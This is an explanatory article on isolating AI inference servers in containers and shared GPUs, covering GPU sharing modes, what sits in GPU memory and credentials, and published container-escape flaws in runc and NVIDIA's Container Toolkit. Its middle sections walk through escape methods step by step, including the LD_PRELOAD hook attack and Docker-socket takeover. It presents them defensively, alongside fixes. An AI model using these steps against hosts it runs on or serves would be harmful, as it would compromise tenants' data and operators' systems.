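# Container and Runtime Security for AI Inference Servers: Escapes, Leftover GPU Memory and Exposed API Keys

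## How a model server runs in a container and what separates its tenants

Container and runtime security for AI inference servers means keeping the programs that serve AI models apart from one another and from the machines they run on. An inference server, such as vLLM, Triton or Ollama, is a program that loads a trained model and answers requests to it. Operators commonly run one in a container, a group of processes with its own view of files, network and users. All containers on a machine, called the host, share its operating system kernel.

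Those other containers may belong to other tenants, meaning customers or teams who have no reason to trust each other. Tenants sometimes share a graphics processor (GPU) as well, to cut costs. *Berth*, a study of GPU sharing (Khodabandehlou, Alizadeh et al., 2026), notes that operators reserve GPUs for their worst-case load and that most of this capacity then sits idle.

When a customer's application queries a hosted language model, it sends a prompt and an API key, a string that identifies the account. The request arrives at a gateway, a front-end program that checks the key, counts usage, picks one of several identical servers and forwards the request over an internal network to that server's container. There, the inference server splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words, each with a number) and batches the request with others. It then copies the token numbers into the GPU's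 memory and launches a long series of small GPU programs. Engineers also call these programs "kernels", but they are unrelated to the kernel of an operating system.

The GPU then works in two phases. In prefill, it processes all the tokens of the prompt in parallel (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, *LLMs in Cloud*, 2026). In decoding, it produces the answer one token at a time and reads the whole model again for each token. The server turns the new tokens back into text and streams it through the gateway to the customer.

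By then the prompt has existed in readable form in the gateway and in the server's ordinary memory, and as numbers on the GPU. Batching has also put many customers' requests into one process. The container separates that process from other processes, but only the server's own code separates the requests inside it.

### Containers and the kernel they share

A container starts from an image, a read-only package with the server program, its libraries and its default settings. The image consists of layers, each of which records the files that one build step added, changed or removed. For a model server, the bottom layer might be a small Linux system, followed by NVIDIA's CUDA libraries for GPU computing, some Python packages and then the server. The model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, often stay outside the image because of their size, so the server fetches them when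 it starts. Anyone who controls a layer can put code or settings into the container.

A container runtime such as runc takes the unpacked image, sets up restrictions around it and starts the program inside. The runtime builds the container from several kernel features, because Linux has no single feature that does the whole job. Each feature blocks something different.

Namespaces limit what a process can see, so a server inside its own namespaces sees only its own processes, network interfaces and file tree. Control groups, or cgroups, limit how much memory, processor time and disk traffic the server can use. This stops one tenant from using up the resources others need, but according to Docker's security documentation, cgroups play no role in preventing one container from accessing another's data.

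Capabilities divide the powers of root, the Linux administrator account, into separate permissions. For example, an operator can let a web server use a port number below 1024 without giving it root's other powers. Docker gives containers only an allowlist of capabilities, so root inside a container is much weaker than root on the host. But by default, both have the same user ID. A user namespace can map the container's root to an ordinary user on the host, which limits the damage if someone breaks out of the container. Docker supports user namespaces but leaves this mapping off by default.

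Seccomp filters system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel, for example to open a file or start a process. Runtimes usually come with a default filter. Kubernetes is the most widely used software for running containers across many machines. Its documentation page *Linux kernel security constraints for Pods and containers* gives the example of a filter that rejects `unshare`, a call that attackers used to exploit the kernel vulnerability CVE-2022-0185. The same page notes that attackers can still exploit flaws through the calls a filter allows.

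The host's kernel enforces all of these restrictions, so a flaw in it can undo several at once. According to Docker, a primary risk is that the default capabilities and mounts may not fully isolate a container, either on their own or in combination with a kernel vulnerability. People have escaped from containers in both ways. A virtual machine (VM) has its own kernel, and an attacker inside it must also get past the hypervisor, the software that runs VMs, to reach the host.

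Kubernetes runs containers in pods. Its documentation likens a pod to a set of containers with shared namespaces and storage volumes. An inference pod might hold the server and a helper that downloads weights, with little protection between the two. Kubernetes places each pod on a node, a machine with a container runtime installed. Unless the operator prevents it, pods from different tenants can run on the same node and share its kernel. Each pod also runs under a service account, an identity that software can use to call the Kubernetes API, the interface for controlling the whole cluster.

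An operator can switch off most of the protections with one setting, privileged mode. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a privileged pod receives every Linux capability and runs without its seccomp filter. GPU containers usually don't need privileged mode, because NVIDIA provides a narrower way to give them access to the GPU, but operators may be tempted to use it because it allows access to hardware devices.

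### How a GPU gets into a container

NVIDIA's driver consists of modules in the host's kernel, which control the hardware, and libraries that each GPU application loads to communicate with those modules. The modules and libraries must be exactly the same version. NVIDIA's *Advanced Usage*, an undated page from an early generation of its container tools, describes an attempt to install the libraries inside the image. The resulting image worked only on hosts with the same driver version, so it was not portable. NVIDIA chose instead to leave the libraries out of the image and mount the host's copies into each container at startup.

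Linux represents each GPU as a file, with `/dev/nvidia0` for the first and `/dev/nvidia1` for the second. A program that can open one of these files can send work to that GPU. In the listing NVIDIA publishes, every user on the machine can read and write the files, so file permissions don't separate tenants. Instead, each container has a list of devices it may open. For example, container A may open only `/dev/nvidia0` and container B only `/dev/nvidia1`. Cgroups enforce these lists, so they do control access in this one respect. The environment variable `CUDA_VISIBLE_DEVICES` can also tell a program which GPUs to use, but the program can ignore it, and NVIDIA cautions that it does not guarantee proper isolation.

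Every GPU container must also be able to open two other device files, `/dev/nvidiactl` and `/dev/nvidia-uvm`, which aren't tied to a particular GPU. Tenants therefore send requests to the same driver code in the same kernel even when each has its own GPU, and any of them can reach a flaw in that code.

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit runs on the host and automatically gives containers access to its GPUs. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes how, for Docker and similar systems, the toolkit puts a thin wrapper around runc. The wrapper takes the container's specification, adds a hook (a program to run at a set moment) and passes the result to the real runc. Runc calls the hook after creating the container but before starting the server in it. The hook reads the container's configuration, works out which GPUs the container should get, and calls a command-line tool that puts the devices and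 libraries in place. Since version 1.12.0, the wrapper has also added some devices and mounts directly to the specification.

The hook runs on the host, outside the container, usually with root privileges, and some of its input comes from the container. For example, an image can set its own value for `NVIDIA_VISIBLE_DEVICES`, the variable the toolkit uses to select GPUs. A tenant who supplies an image therefore passes data to a privileged program on the host before any of the tenant's own code runs.

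### Ways to divide a GPU

Operators have five main ways to hand out GPUs, and the word "isolation" covers rather different things in each.

| Mode | Running work | GPU memory | Fatal GPU fault | Kernel and driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole GPU | One tenant only | One tenant at a time | Stays with that tenant | Containers share the host's |
| Time-slicing | Tenants take turns | Common pool, no reserved shares | No isolation | Containers share the host's |
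| MPS | Tenants run at the same moment | Separate address spaces, common cache | Hits every client on the GPU | Containers share the host's |
| MIG | Each tenant has its own processors | Separate memory and cache | Stays in the partition | Containers share the host's |
| vGPU | Turns, or separate MIG partitions | Fixed share reserved for each VM | Stays with the VM | Each VM has its own kernel and guest driver |

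A typical GPU request in Kubernetes gives a pod exclusive access to a whole GPU, according to NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes*. Other tenants then can't watch or disturb the pod's work on the GPU while it runs. Exclusive access doesn't remove the risks from the next tenant to get the same GPU or from the driver that tenants share.

With time-slicing, an administrator can have a machine with one GPU advertise four, and the pods that receive them take turns on the physical GPU. Khodabandehlou and colleagues found that each turn lasted about 2 milliseconds on a data-center GPU. GPU programs from different processes never ran at the same time, and the scheduler interrupted long programs to let those of other processes run. Tenants still slowed each other down. A tiny program that took 0.05 milliseconds on an idle GPU took a median of 0.27 milliseconds beside a neighbour running heavy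 matrix multiplications, and 2.26 milliseconds at worst.

Time-slicing does not reserve a share of GPU memory for each tenant or stop one tenant's crash from affecting the others. NVIDIA says it provides no memory or fault isolation, though that statement is probably narrower than it sounds. Each process still has its own GPU context and address space, so a program cannot simply read another tenant's data.

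Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several processes run on the GPU at once. NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* describes its clients' address spaces as fully isolated, but if one client causes a fatal GPU fault, every client on that GPU receives the error, and the failure can spread to clients on another GPU. In NVIDIA's example, client A runs on GPU 0, client B on GPUs 0 and 1, and client C on GPU 1. A fault by A also brings down C, because B uses both GPUs.

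MPS is a poor choice for tenants who distrust each other. An MPS server normally accepts one Linux user at a time. A multi-user mode removes this restriction, but NVIDIA tells administrators to first make sure they can safely disregard isolation between users. Kubernetes' *GPU sharing with Multi-Process Service* recommends MPS for cooperating workloads. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026) calls MPS unsuitable for sharing between users because faults can spread between them, and notes that it also leaves the GPU's level-2 cache shared.

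Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides a GPU's hardware into as many as seven partitions. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the feature, each has separate paths through the entire memory system, including its own cache banks and memory controllers. An A100 with 40 GB of memory, for instance, yields seven partitions of 5 GB. Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026), in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, ran two competing image-recognition processes on an A100 and found a high level of isolation under MIG. However, they tested whether each inference met its deadline, which doesn't rule out information leaking between partitions. MIG partitions still share at least one component, the last level of the cache used to translate memory addresses, as *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (2025) reports from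 earlier work. Researchers have also picked up signals from neighbouring MIG partitions.

MIG's isolation also covers only the GPU. The attack study *PAGE404* (2026) examines a setup where each user has a separate MIG partition in a separate container, and notes that these containers still share one NVIDIA driver in the host's kernel.

NVIDIA's virtual GPU product, vGPU, gives each tenant a VM with its own kernel and guest driver. A manager on the hypervisor divides the physical GPU. Each virtual GPU gets a fixed amount of memory, which stays reserved until the operator destroys that virtual GPU, according to NVIDIA's *Overview* of the product. The VMs either take turns on the GPU's processors or use separate MIG partitions. Of the five modes, only vGPU itself gives tenants separate kernels, though an operator can also pass a whole GPU through to a VM. *PAGE404* excludes vGPU because NVIDIA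 does not support it on ARM platforms.

Khodabandehlou and colleagues ran image-recognition requests with a 15-millisecond deadline next to a training job. When the requests had the GPU to themselves, 97.3% met the deadline. Under time-slicing 64.9% did, and under MPS none did, even with a higher priority. A MIG partition protects the requests but sits idle whenever they stop. An operator who wants strong separation therefore has to accept idle hardware, which sharing was meant to prevent.

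### What lies in GPU memory

A GPU has several kinds of memory, which hold different parts of a model's work. Registers are the fastest and smallest. Each register belongs to a single thread, one of the thousands of parallel strands in a GPU program, and holds a number the thread is working on. The next fastest is a small memory inside each of the GPU's processors, which a group of threads uses to exchange partial results. NVIDIA calls it shared memory, while other makers and the OpenCL programming standard call it local memory. The name "shared" refers to sharing between threads of one program, not between tenants. On recent data-center GPUs, registers and shared memory each total at most a few hundred kilobytes per processor.

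Large data, including the model's weights, is kept in the GPU's global memory, the tens or hundreds of gigabytes beside its processors. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes how the server copies the weights there from the host's memory when it starts. They stay unchanged, mostly in large continuous blocks, for as long as the service runs. Jain and colleagues consider this useful to a thief, because the regular layout is enough to work out where one layer of the model ends and the next begins.

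Activations, the intermediate results of the current calculation, are short-lived. They pass through registers and shared memory in small tiles. The server writes the larger ones to global memory and soon reuses the space, but the data is not automatically erased when the server finishes with it.

The KV cache falls in between. To produce the next token, a language model needs two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token at every layer. Recomputing them each time would be wasteful, so the server keeps them in global memory while the conversation continues, and often longer in case another request begins with the same text. Take a model with 32 layers and, in each layer, 8 parallel "heads" that each store 128 values as 2-byte numbers. The leading 2 stands for the key and the value:

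2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes = 128 KiB per token

128 KiB × 4,096 tokens = 512 MiB

A conversation of 4,096 tokens is perhaps 16 kilobytes of plain English, so its KV cache is about thirty thousand times larger than the text. The caches for thirty-two such conversations fill 16 GiB, about as much as the weights of an eight-billion-parameter model at 2 bytes each. The cache grows in proportion to both the length and the number of conversations, and Noor and colleagues describe tens of gigabytes for a single long session. An eavesdropper who reads the weights obtains the provider's property, while activations and the KV cache contain data derived from what customers typed.

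### The keys in and around a server

An attacker needs some access to memory to steal a model or a prompt, but may only need to read a configuration file to steal a credential. The consequences depend on which credential is stolen.

Customers send some API keys with each request, and the server or its gateway checks them. A thief who obtains one can use the model on the customer's account. The harm is mostly the resulting charges, but the thief can also reach any stored data the account has access to.

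Other keys belong to the server, which uses them to access outside services. It may need one key to download weights from a private store and another to write logs to a database. A gateway that forwards requests to several commercial models holds a key for each. Operators commonly pass these keys to the container as environment variables or small files, where any code that runs as the server can read them. An attacker who copies them gains access to systems outside the container and keeps that access after the container is gone.

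Many operators don't deliberately add the Kubernetes token in their pods. Kubernetes' *Service Accounts* explains that a pod automatically receives its service account's credentials by default, and that since version 1.22 these have been a short-lived token that Kubernetes replaces at intervals. The token also becomes invalid when someone deletes the pod, according to Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods*. Earlier versions created long-term credentials, and an administrator can still make a token that never expires. Rotation limits the use of a copied token, but it does little against an intruder who remains in the container and can read the next one. The token's permissions depend on the roles an administrator has attached to the account, and can range from listing the jobs in one part of the cluster to controlling all of it. Most inference servers don't need to call the Kubernetes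 API, so the token exposes them to risk without any benefit.

### Three attackers

The remote client is an attacker who can only send requests, and so can reach only the gateway and the code that handles requests. This attacker may have a paid account, or no account if the server is exposed to the internet without a key check. GPU partitions and namespaces matter only if a flaw in the request-handling code lets the attacker run commands inside the container with all the server's rights.

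The second attacker is a tenant who supplies something the provider runs: an image, a model or a GPU program. This tenant can execute code without exploiting a flaw, because running customers' code is the service the provider sells. The kernel, the toolkit, the driver and the GPU's sharing mode are the remaining barriers. *PAGE404* assumes such an attacker, with an ordinary container, a MIG partition and no administrator rights. A stranger who publishes a doctored model can reach nearly the same position when an operator downloads it and the loading software runs code hidden in the file.

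An attacker with a stolen API key can send requests that look like the rightful owner's without breaking the isolation between tenants. The key may have come from a public code repository, a laptop or an earlier break-in. Giving every tenant a separate VM and GPU would not stop this attacker; only limits on what the key allows, someone noticing unusual use, or the owner cancelling the key would.

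## Analyses of flaws that let a container take over its host

An attacker who escapes from a container reaches the host and usually everything on it: other tenants' files and processes, the keys in their environment variables and the models they have loaded. On a Kubernetes node, the attacker may also reach the kubelet, the program Kubernetes uses to manage that machine, and so control every other pod there. From there the attacker could compromise the whole cluster, according to *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025), an overview from CNCF, the foundation that hosts the Kubernetes project.

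*Towards Improving Container Security* traces escapes to dangerous container settings, bugs in the Linux kernel, and flaws in container runtimes such as runc. On GPU servers, NVIDIA's toolkit and driver are another source because they also run on the host with high privileges.

Most of the evidence on escapes comes from people who read the code, found a flaw and often built a working attack on a test machine. Their analyses prove that certain versions of the software allowed an escape from the container to the host, but don't show whether anyone used it against a real service.

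### Dangerous settings

Some containers can take over the host without exploiting a software flaw because of how the operator configured them. The clearest example is privileged mode, which switches off most of a container's protections. In Docker, it also gives the container access to all the host's devices, including its disks. A process running as root in such a container can mount the host's disk and change any file on it. Binnie (2026), in *Leaky Container*, considers running containers this way "either incompetent or complacent".

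Mounting the Docker socket in a container gives away just as much control of the host, though it looks less dangerous. Docker runs on the host as a service with root privileges and accepts commands from other programs through a special file, the socket. Build systems often need to start containers, so their operators mount the socket in the container that runs the build. Any process that can open the socket can tell Docker to start a second container that is privileged and has the host's files mounted inside. Binnie describes mounting the socket this way as a common mistake in automated build-and-test pipelines.

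Operators also mount ordinary host directories in containers. A team might keep one copy of a large model on the host and let ten inference servers load it from there. If the servers can write to that directory, an attacker who controls one of them can replace the model that the other nine will load. The risk is greater if the writable directory contains files that the host executes or trusts, such as scheduled jobs or login keys, because the attacker can then add a job that the host will run as root.

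*A Systematic Mapping Study on Risks and Vulnerabilities in Software Containers* (Sroor, Das and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found 11 categories of Kubernetes security misconfiguration in 92 open-source repositories. The configurations published in those repositories may differ from what runs in production.

### Links, paths and the moment between check and use

Many of the software flaws arise because a program running as root on the host has to work with files inside a container, for example to copy data out or mount a library. The container controls those files, and some of them may be symbolic links, which redirect to another path. Inside the container, a link to `/etc` leads to the container's own `/etc`. If a host program follows the same link using the host's file system, it reaches the host's `/etc`, where the machine keeps its accounts and settings.

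The kernel doesn't stop a host program from following a path out of a container. *Bulkhead* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the container and the host share one mechanism for looking up files, which cannot tell a container's file from a host's file when a host program requests one. Each tool must therefore check for itself that a path stays inside the container.

Some tools omit the check. Others check the path and then look it up again when they use it, so the path can change in between. Suppose a host program confirms that a path is an ordinary directory before unpacking an archive there. If a process in the container replaces the directory with a link to `/etc` after the check, the host program unpacks the archive into the host's `/etc`. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race.

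Fan and colleagues counted 47 publicly reported flaws of both kinds in container software between 2017 and 2026. At least five were in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. They then built a tool that uses a language model to search for more, and ran it on 82 container-related projects. It found 20 new flaws in 18 of them. The tool reports a flaw only after a test attack has crossed the container's boundary, so these findings are stronger evidence than suspicious-looking code would be. The developers acknowledged the flaws, though only three had CVE numbers when the study appeared.

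A more complete remedy would be for the kernel to distinguish a container's files from the host's. Researchers have built a kernel extension that does this, but the Linux project has not accepted it. Developers instead fix one flaw at a time, and a fix can undo an earlier one. Runc's developers fixed a race condition, CVE-2019-19921, and later changed the same code to fix another flaw, CVE-2021-30465. The second change brought the race condition back, and nobody disclosed this until 2023.

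To test how easily a repair goes wrong, Fan and colleagues also gave 25 known flaws, each with a correct description, to a general-purpose coding agent running a 2026 OpenAI model. The agent produced 22 patches that compiled, but the original attack still worked against four of them. Three historical patches written by humans were too strict, stopping the attack by rejecting all symbolic links, including harmless ones that stay inside the container.

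### Three flaws in runc

Runc sets up the containers for Docker and most Kubernetes clusters, so a flaw in it affects AI and non-AI workloads alike. In early 2024 its developers fixed CVE-2024-21626, the best known of a group of flaws named "Leaky Vessels". Runc accidentally left open a handle to a host directory while starting a container. An image could set its working directory through that handle, so that its program started outside the container's own files. Binnie reproduced the attack and reports a severity score of 8.6 out of 10.

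The same kind of mistake had caused earlier escapes. *Towards Improving Container Security* examined 59 CVEs in 11 runtimes and found nine publicly available escape exploits. In all nine, something belonging to the host had leaked into the container.

In November 2025, runc's maintainers disclosed three more flaws that allow a full escape, which Sarai (2025) explains in their advisory, *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*. The flaws concern `/proc`, a directory in which Linux presents the kernel's state and settings as files. A container needs some of these files, but changing certain others would affect the whole host. Runc therefore covers the sensitive ones or makes them read-only before it starts the container's program.

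runc hides a file by mounting the container's own `/dev/null`, a device that always reads as empty, on top of it. In CVE-2025-31133, an attacker replaces that device with a link to a sensitive `/proc` file at the right moment, and runc mounts the linked file instead and leaves it writable. One such file holds the name of a program that the kernel runs when a process crashes. This program runs with full privileges on the host, outside any namespace, so anyone who can write to the file can run code on the host. Another file lets the attacker crash the machine.

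While working on the fix, the developers found a simpler variant. If the attacker deleted `/dev/null`, runc ignored the error and left the sensitive files uncovered. This leaks information from the kernel but doesn't by itself give the attacker control of the host.

CVE-2025-52565 allows the same substitution on the container's console, the device for its text input and output. Runc mounts a terminal device there, and an attacker can swap that device for a link to a `/proc` file, with the same result.

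CVE-2025-52881 lets an attacker redirect runc's own writes. AppArmor and SELinux, two widely used Linux security modules, restrict a process according to a label or profile, which runc applies by writing to a file in `/proc`. If an attacker redirects that write to a harmless file, the container runs without the restriction. With more effort, the attacker can redirect a write to one of the dangerous files, and runc then makes the damaging change with its own privileges.

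This attack derives from CVE-2019-19921, the race condition that had already come back once. The 2019 fix made runc verify that it was writing to a real `/proc` file, so the newer attack redirects the write to a different real one. Sarai writes that the maintainers knew such an attack was possible and had discussed it publicly as future work. They were still building a more thorough defence when others reported the flaw.

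The usual second lines of defence performed unevenly:

| Protection | CVE-2025-31133 | CVE-2025-52565 |
|---|---|---|
| User namespace without the host's root | Blocks the attack | Blocks the attack |
| No root user inside the container | Blocks the attack | Blocks the attack |
| Default AppArmor profile | Blocks the attack | Does not help |
| Default SELinux policy | Does not help | Should block the attack |

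An attacker who also exploits CVE-2025-52881 can bypass both AppArmor and SELinux, so the most dependable protections against the other two flaws are user namespaces and containers without a root user. For CVE-2025-52881, Sarai recommends rootless containers, where runc has no root privileges on the host. Versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 of runc fix all three flaws.

Each flaw allows a full escape and has a score of 7.3. Sarai explains that this score is for runc itself and would probably be much higher for Docker or Kubernetes. All three attacks require a container with custom mounts, which in practice means an untrusted image or build file. A customer who is allowed to upload an image could therefore use them, but someone who can only send prompts to a model could not.

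Switching to another runtime would not have been safe, because youki and crun appeared to have similar flaws, according to Sarai. LXC, an older container system, also seemed to have some of these bugs, but its developers don't treat them as security issues because they regard any container without a user namespace as fundamentally insecure.

### The NVIDIA Container Toolkit

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit runs as root on the host and handles files from an untrusted image before all the container's restrictions are in place, as runc does in the most error-prone part of its work. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, chose to study the toolkit for this reason and found CVE-2024-0132, which NVIDIA fixed in September 2024.

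The flaw came from a compatibility feature for images that contain newer CUDA libraries than the host has. The toolkit made these libraries available by mounting them from one directory of the container to another. It first listed the library files and resolved any links, so that every path stayed inside the container. Then it mounted the files one by one, using the paths it had already checked.

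Wiz arranged the directories in its container image so that mounting the first item replaced the folder containing the rest. An entry that had been an ordinary file during the check was now a link leading out of the container. The toolkit followed the link and mounted the host's entire file system inside the container. The attacker only had to prepare the image and didn't need the lucky timing that many races of this kind depend on, because the toolkit's own first mount made the change.

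Read-only access to the host's files was enough for a takeover, because a program can send commands through a socket even when it can't write to the disk. Wiz's researchers opened the host's Docker socket, started a privileged container and took full control of the host. An operator who had kept the Docker socket out of every container would still have been vulnerable.

The flaw also affected gVisor, a sandbox that many providers use for stronger isolation because it puts an extra layer between a container and the host's kernel. Wiz could mount host files in a gVisor container, although the final step through the Docker socket needed adjusting on some Linux systems. The extra layer didn't prevent the mount because the toolkit ran on the host, outside the sandbox.

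CSA Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024), a government alert, lists toolkit versions up to 1.16.1 as affected. AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities, gives the flaw a score of 9.0 and describes the default configuration as vulnerable. Systems that used the Container Device Interface (CDI), a standard way of describing a device and the files it needs, were not affected because CDI bypassed the faulty code.

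NVIDIA's first fix, in version 1.16.2, was incomplete. It restricted mounts whose source was a symbolic link, but an attacker could still bypass it with a shared volume (storage that more than one container can use) and a well-timed change. *CVE-2025-23359* (Yupeng, 2025) credits the discovery to Lei Wang of Huawei, who also reported the first of the three runc flaws. Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* also reports that the September 2024 update left systems open to escape.

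Wiz withheld its technical details until NVIDIA fixed the bypass in version 1.17.4, in February 2025. This time NVIDIA changed the design as well as the check. The toolkit no longer mounts the image's compatibility libraries in the default library path unless an administrator enables this, according to NVIDIA's entry in GCVE's *CVE-2025-23359* (2025). Removing a risky operation is usually safer than adding checks to it, but some users needed the feature, and the next flaw appeared in a hook that provided it.

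### CVE-2025-23266, step by step

Wiz's researchers demonstrated this flaw in May 2025 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking competition, and earned $30,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking*. It involves no link or race. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes how a host program accepted settings from the image it was preparing:

1. The attacker builds an image that contains a malicious library. The image also sets `LD_PRELOAD`, an environment variable that makes a Linux program load a chosen library before its own.
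2. The attacker gets a GPU host to run the image, perhaps as a paying customer of a service that accepts customers' containers.
3. The toolkit adds its hooks to the container's specification. While creating the container, runc starts one of these hooks as a privileged process on the host.
4. The hook inherits the image's environment variables, including `LD_PRELOAD`. Its working directory is the container's file system, so it can find the attacker's library there.
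5. The hook loads the library and runs the attacker's code with root privileges on the host. The container's own program has not even started.

Namespaces, capabilities and seccomp don't help, because they restrict processes in the container and the hook runs outside it. The flaw depended on the type of hook, of which the standard for container runtimes offers several. Wiz explains that a "prestart" hook runs in a clean environment, but NVIDIA had used a "createContainer" hook, which inherits the image's environment variables unless the developer specifies otherwise.

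NVIDIA fixed the flaw in toolkit version 1.17.8. Operators who could not update at once could disable the compatibility hook by setting `disable-cuda-compat-lib-hook` to true in the toolkit's configuration file. With the hook disabled, images that rely on newer CUDA libraries than the host's driver supports may stop working. More generally, a privileged program should start with a clean environment so that an image cannot choose what the program loads.

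The GPU Operator, NVIDIA's software for installing the driver and toolkit across a Kubernetes cluster, includes a copy of the toolkit, but published lists differ on which Operator versions were vulnerable. Wiz lists versions up to and including 25.3.1, while NVIDIA's entry in MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) lists them only up to and including 25.3.0. A notice from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, repeats NVIDIA's table and gives 25.3.1 as the fixed version. Wiz also advises only users with a version before 25.3.1 to install the patched toolkit separately, so NVIDIA's figure is almost certainly right.

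According to NVIDIA's entry, Toolkit versions before 1.17.5 were vulnerable to this flaw only in CDI mode. But CDI mode was the recommended workaround for CVE-2025-23359 in versions up to 1.17.3, so an operator who had switched to it instead of updating would have avoided one escape and become exposed to another.

In the MITRE record, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, marks exploitation as "none". CISA made that assessment on July 18, 2025, three days after NVIDIA's bulletin and one day after Wiz published its method, so it is weak evidence about what attackers did later. Wiz's demonstration shows that the attack works, but a provider would need to search its own records of customers' images to find out whether anyone had tried it.

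### The race of July 2026

On July 1, 2026, NVIDIA published CVE-2026-24260, another race condition in the toolkit, between checking something and using it. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) reproduces NVIDIA's entry, which gives the flaw a score of 8.5 and lists code execution, higher privileges and data tampering as possible effects. The entry doesn't identify the operation that contains the race or use the word "escape". The score indicates that an attack can affect more than the vulnerable component, which is consistent with an escape but is weaker evidence than the detailed demonstrations for the earlier flaws.

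The fix is in version 1.19.1. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists no workaround that meets the company's standards, so operators have to update. NVIDIA's software catalogue dates 1.19.1 to May 21, almost six weeks before the company described the flaw, so anyone who installed updates promptly was protected before the announcement. Users of Amazon's version of Linux waited longer, since AWS's update advisory, *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2026-297* (2026), dates from July 20. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) also lists exploitation as "none", again based on an assessment made around the time of publication.

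The table gives the affected versions of both products. For CVE-2025-23359, the GPU Operator's range comes from Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-6424*.

| Flaw | Cause | Toolkit affected | GPU Operator affected | Toolkit fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | Path changed between check and use | Up to 1.16.1 | Up to 24.6.1 | 1.16.2 (incomplete) |
| CVE-2025-23359 | Bypass of the first fix | Up to 1.17.3 | Up to 24.9.1 | 1.17.4 |
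| CVE-2025-23266 | Host hook used the image's variables | Up to 1.17.7; before 1.17.5, only in CDI mode | Up to 25.3.0; before 25.3.0, only in CDI mode | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | Race between check and use | Up to 1.19.0 | Up to 26.3.1 | 1.19.1 |

Wiz concludes that containers should not be the only barrier between tenants and recommends adding a stronger one, such as a virtual machine. Wiz sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in such warnings. Still, after four serious flaws in under two years, one of them in a patch, it is hard to argue that the toolkit alone can isolate customers who supply their own images from each other.

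### The GPU driver and the shared kernel

The toolkit does most of its work before the server starts, but the container keeps sending requests to NVIDIA's driver for as long as it runs. Part of that driver runs in the host's kernel with the kernel's full privileges. An ordinary web server doesn't need access to the driver, so a GPU container has more ways to attack the kernel than a web server with otherwise identical settings.

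Seccomp offers little protection here. GPU programs send most of their requests to the driver through one general-purpose system call, `ioctl`, and blocking it would stop the GPU from working. Seccomp can examine the numbers passed with the call but not the larger data structures those numbers point to, so a malformed request may look just like a valid one.

AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-24187)* describes a recent driver flaw, a use-after-free, in which software keeps using memory after releasing it. If an attacker can fill that memory with chosen data before the software uses it again, the software may act on that data. The update covers NVIDIA's Linux driver and the Virtual GPU Manager, which runs on the hypervisor when tenants have separate virtual machines. Tenants with their own kernels therefore still share some NVIDIA code. Whether a container could use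 this flaw to escape depends on where in the driver it lies, and an attacker would need further steps to exploit it.

In *A Measurement Study on Linux Container Security* (2018), Lin, Lei and colleagues ran 88 published exploits against containers with Docker's default settings. Fifty (57%) worked. Most of these did not threaten the host, but 11 broke the container's isolation and gained root privileges.

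All 11 exploits followed the same steps. They first located the kernel in memory, since Linux randomizes its position to make attacks harder. They then used a kernel bug, such as a use-after-free or a race, to overwrite an address that the kernel would later jump to. Finally, they turned off two processor protections and called the kernel function that grants root credentials. Lin and colleagues restricted access to that function and stopped all 11 with negligible slowdown, though an attacker who knew of this defence might look for another route.

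They also found that capabilities, seccomp and security modules did more than namespaces and cgroups to prevent attackers from gaining root. These protections depend on each other, so a container with too many capabilities could get around an otherwise strict seccomp filter. Privileged mode is especially harmful on a GPU host because it removes the protections that worked best and leaves the large GPU driver exposed.

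The study by Lin and colleagues is better known for classifying 223 container exploits by consequence (leaked information, remote control, denial of service or higher privileges) and by the layer they attacked (web application, server, library or kernel). About 59% attacked the web application layer, where an attack mainly harms the application itself. Of those aimed at the kernel, 76% could raise the attacker's privileges.

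The researchers selected the 223 exploits as ones that "might be effective" on containers, so the number isn't a count of escapes, although the abstract describes the exploits as effective. They took 400 Linux exploits from a public database in October 2017, the latest 100 in each of four categories, and removed those that would probably fail in a container, such as attacks on web browsers. They ran only 88, after discarding duplicates and exploits that failed even on ordinary Linux. The 57% is therefore a result for a selected set of old exploits and doesn't measure the chance that an attack on a current server will succeed. *Threat Modeling and Security Analysis of Containers* (2021) also points out that the study concentrated on privilege escalation and on kernel settings that defend against it.

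### Crossing a cluster without escaping

An attacker in a Kubernetes cluster may be able to reach another tenant's secrets without compromising the host. Clusters often run Operators, programs such as NVIDIA's GPU Operator that manage complex applications automatically. A user requests, for instance, a database with three copies, and the Operator sets it up. Since Operators serve many users, they often have permission to act throughout the cluster.

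Kubernetes separates those users with namespaces, which divide the cluster's resources into groups. These are unrelated to the Linux namespaces around a container. An administrator can limit a tenant to one group. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied Operators that undermine this separation in *Breaking the Bulkhead*.

In the main example, an Operator needs an API key and lets the user specify where the key is stored. The attacker submits a request in their own namespace but names a key in another tenant's namespace. Kubernetes accepts the request because the attacker is allowed to create it there. The Operator then uses its wider permissions to fetch that key and may reveal it to the attacker. The Operator should have checked that the user had access to the key, or read keys only from the user's namespace.

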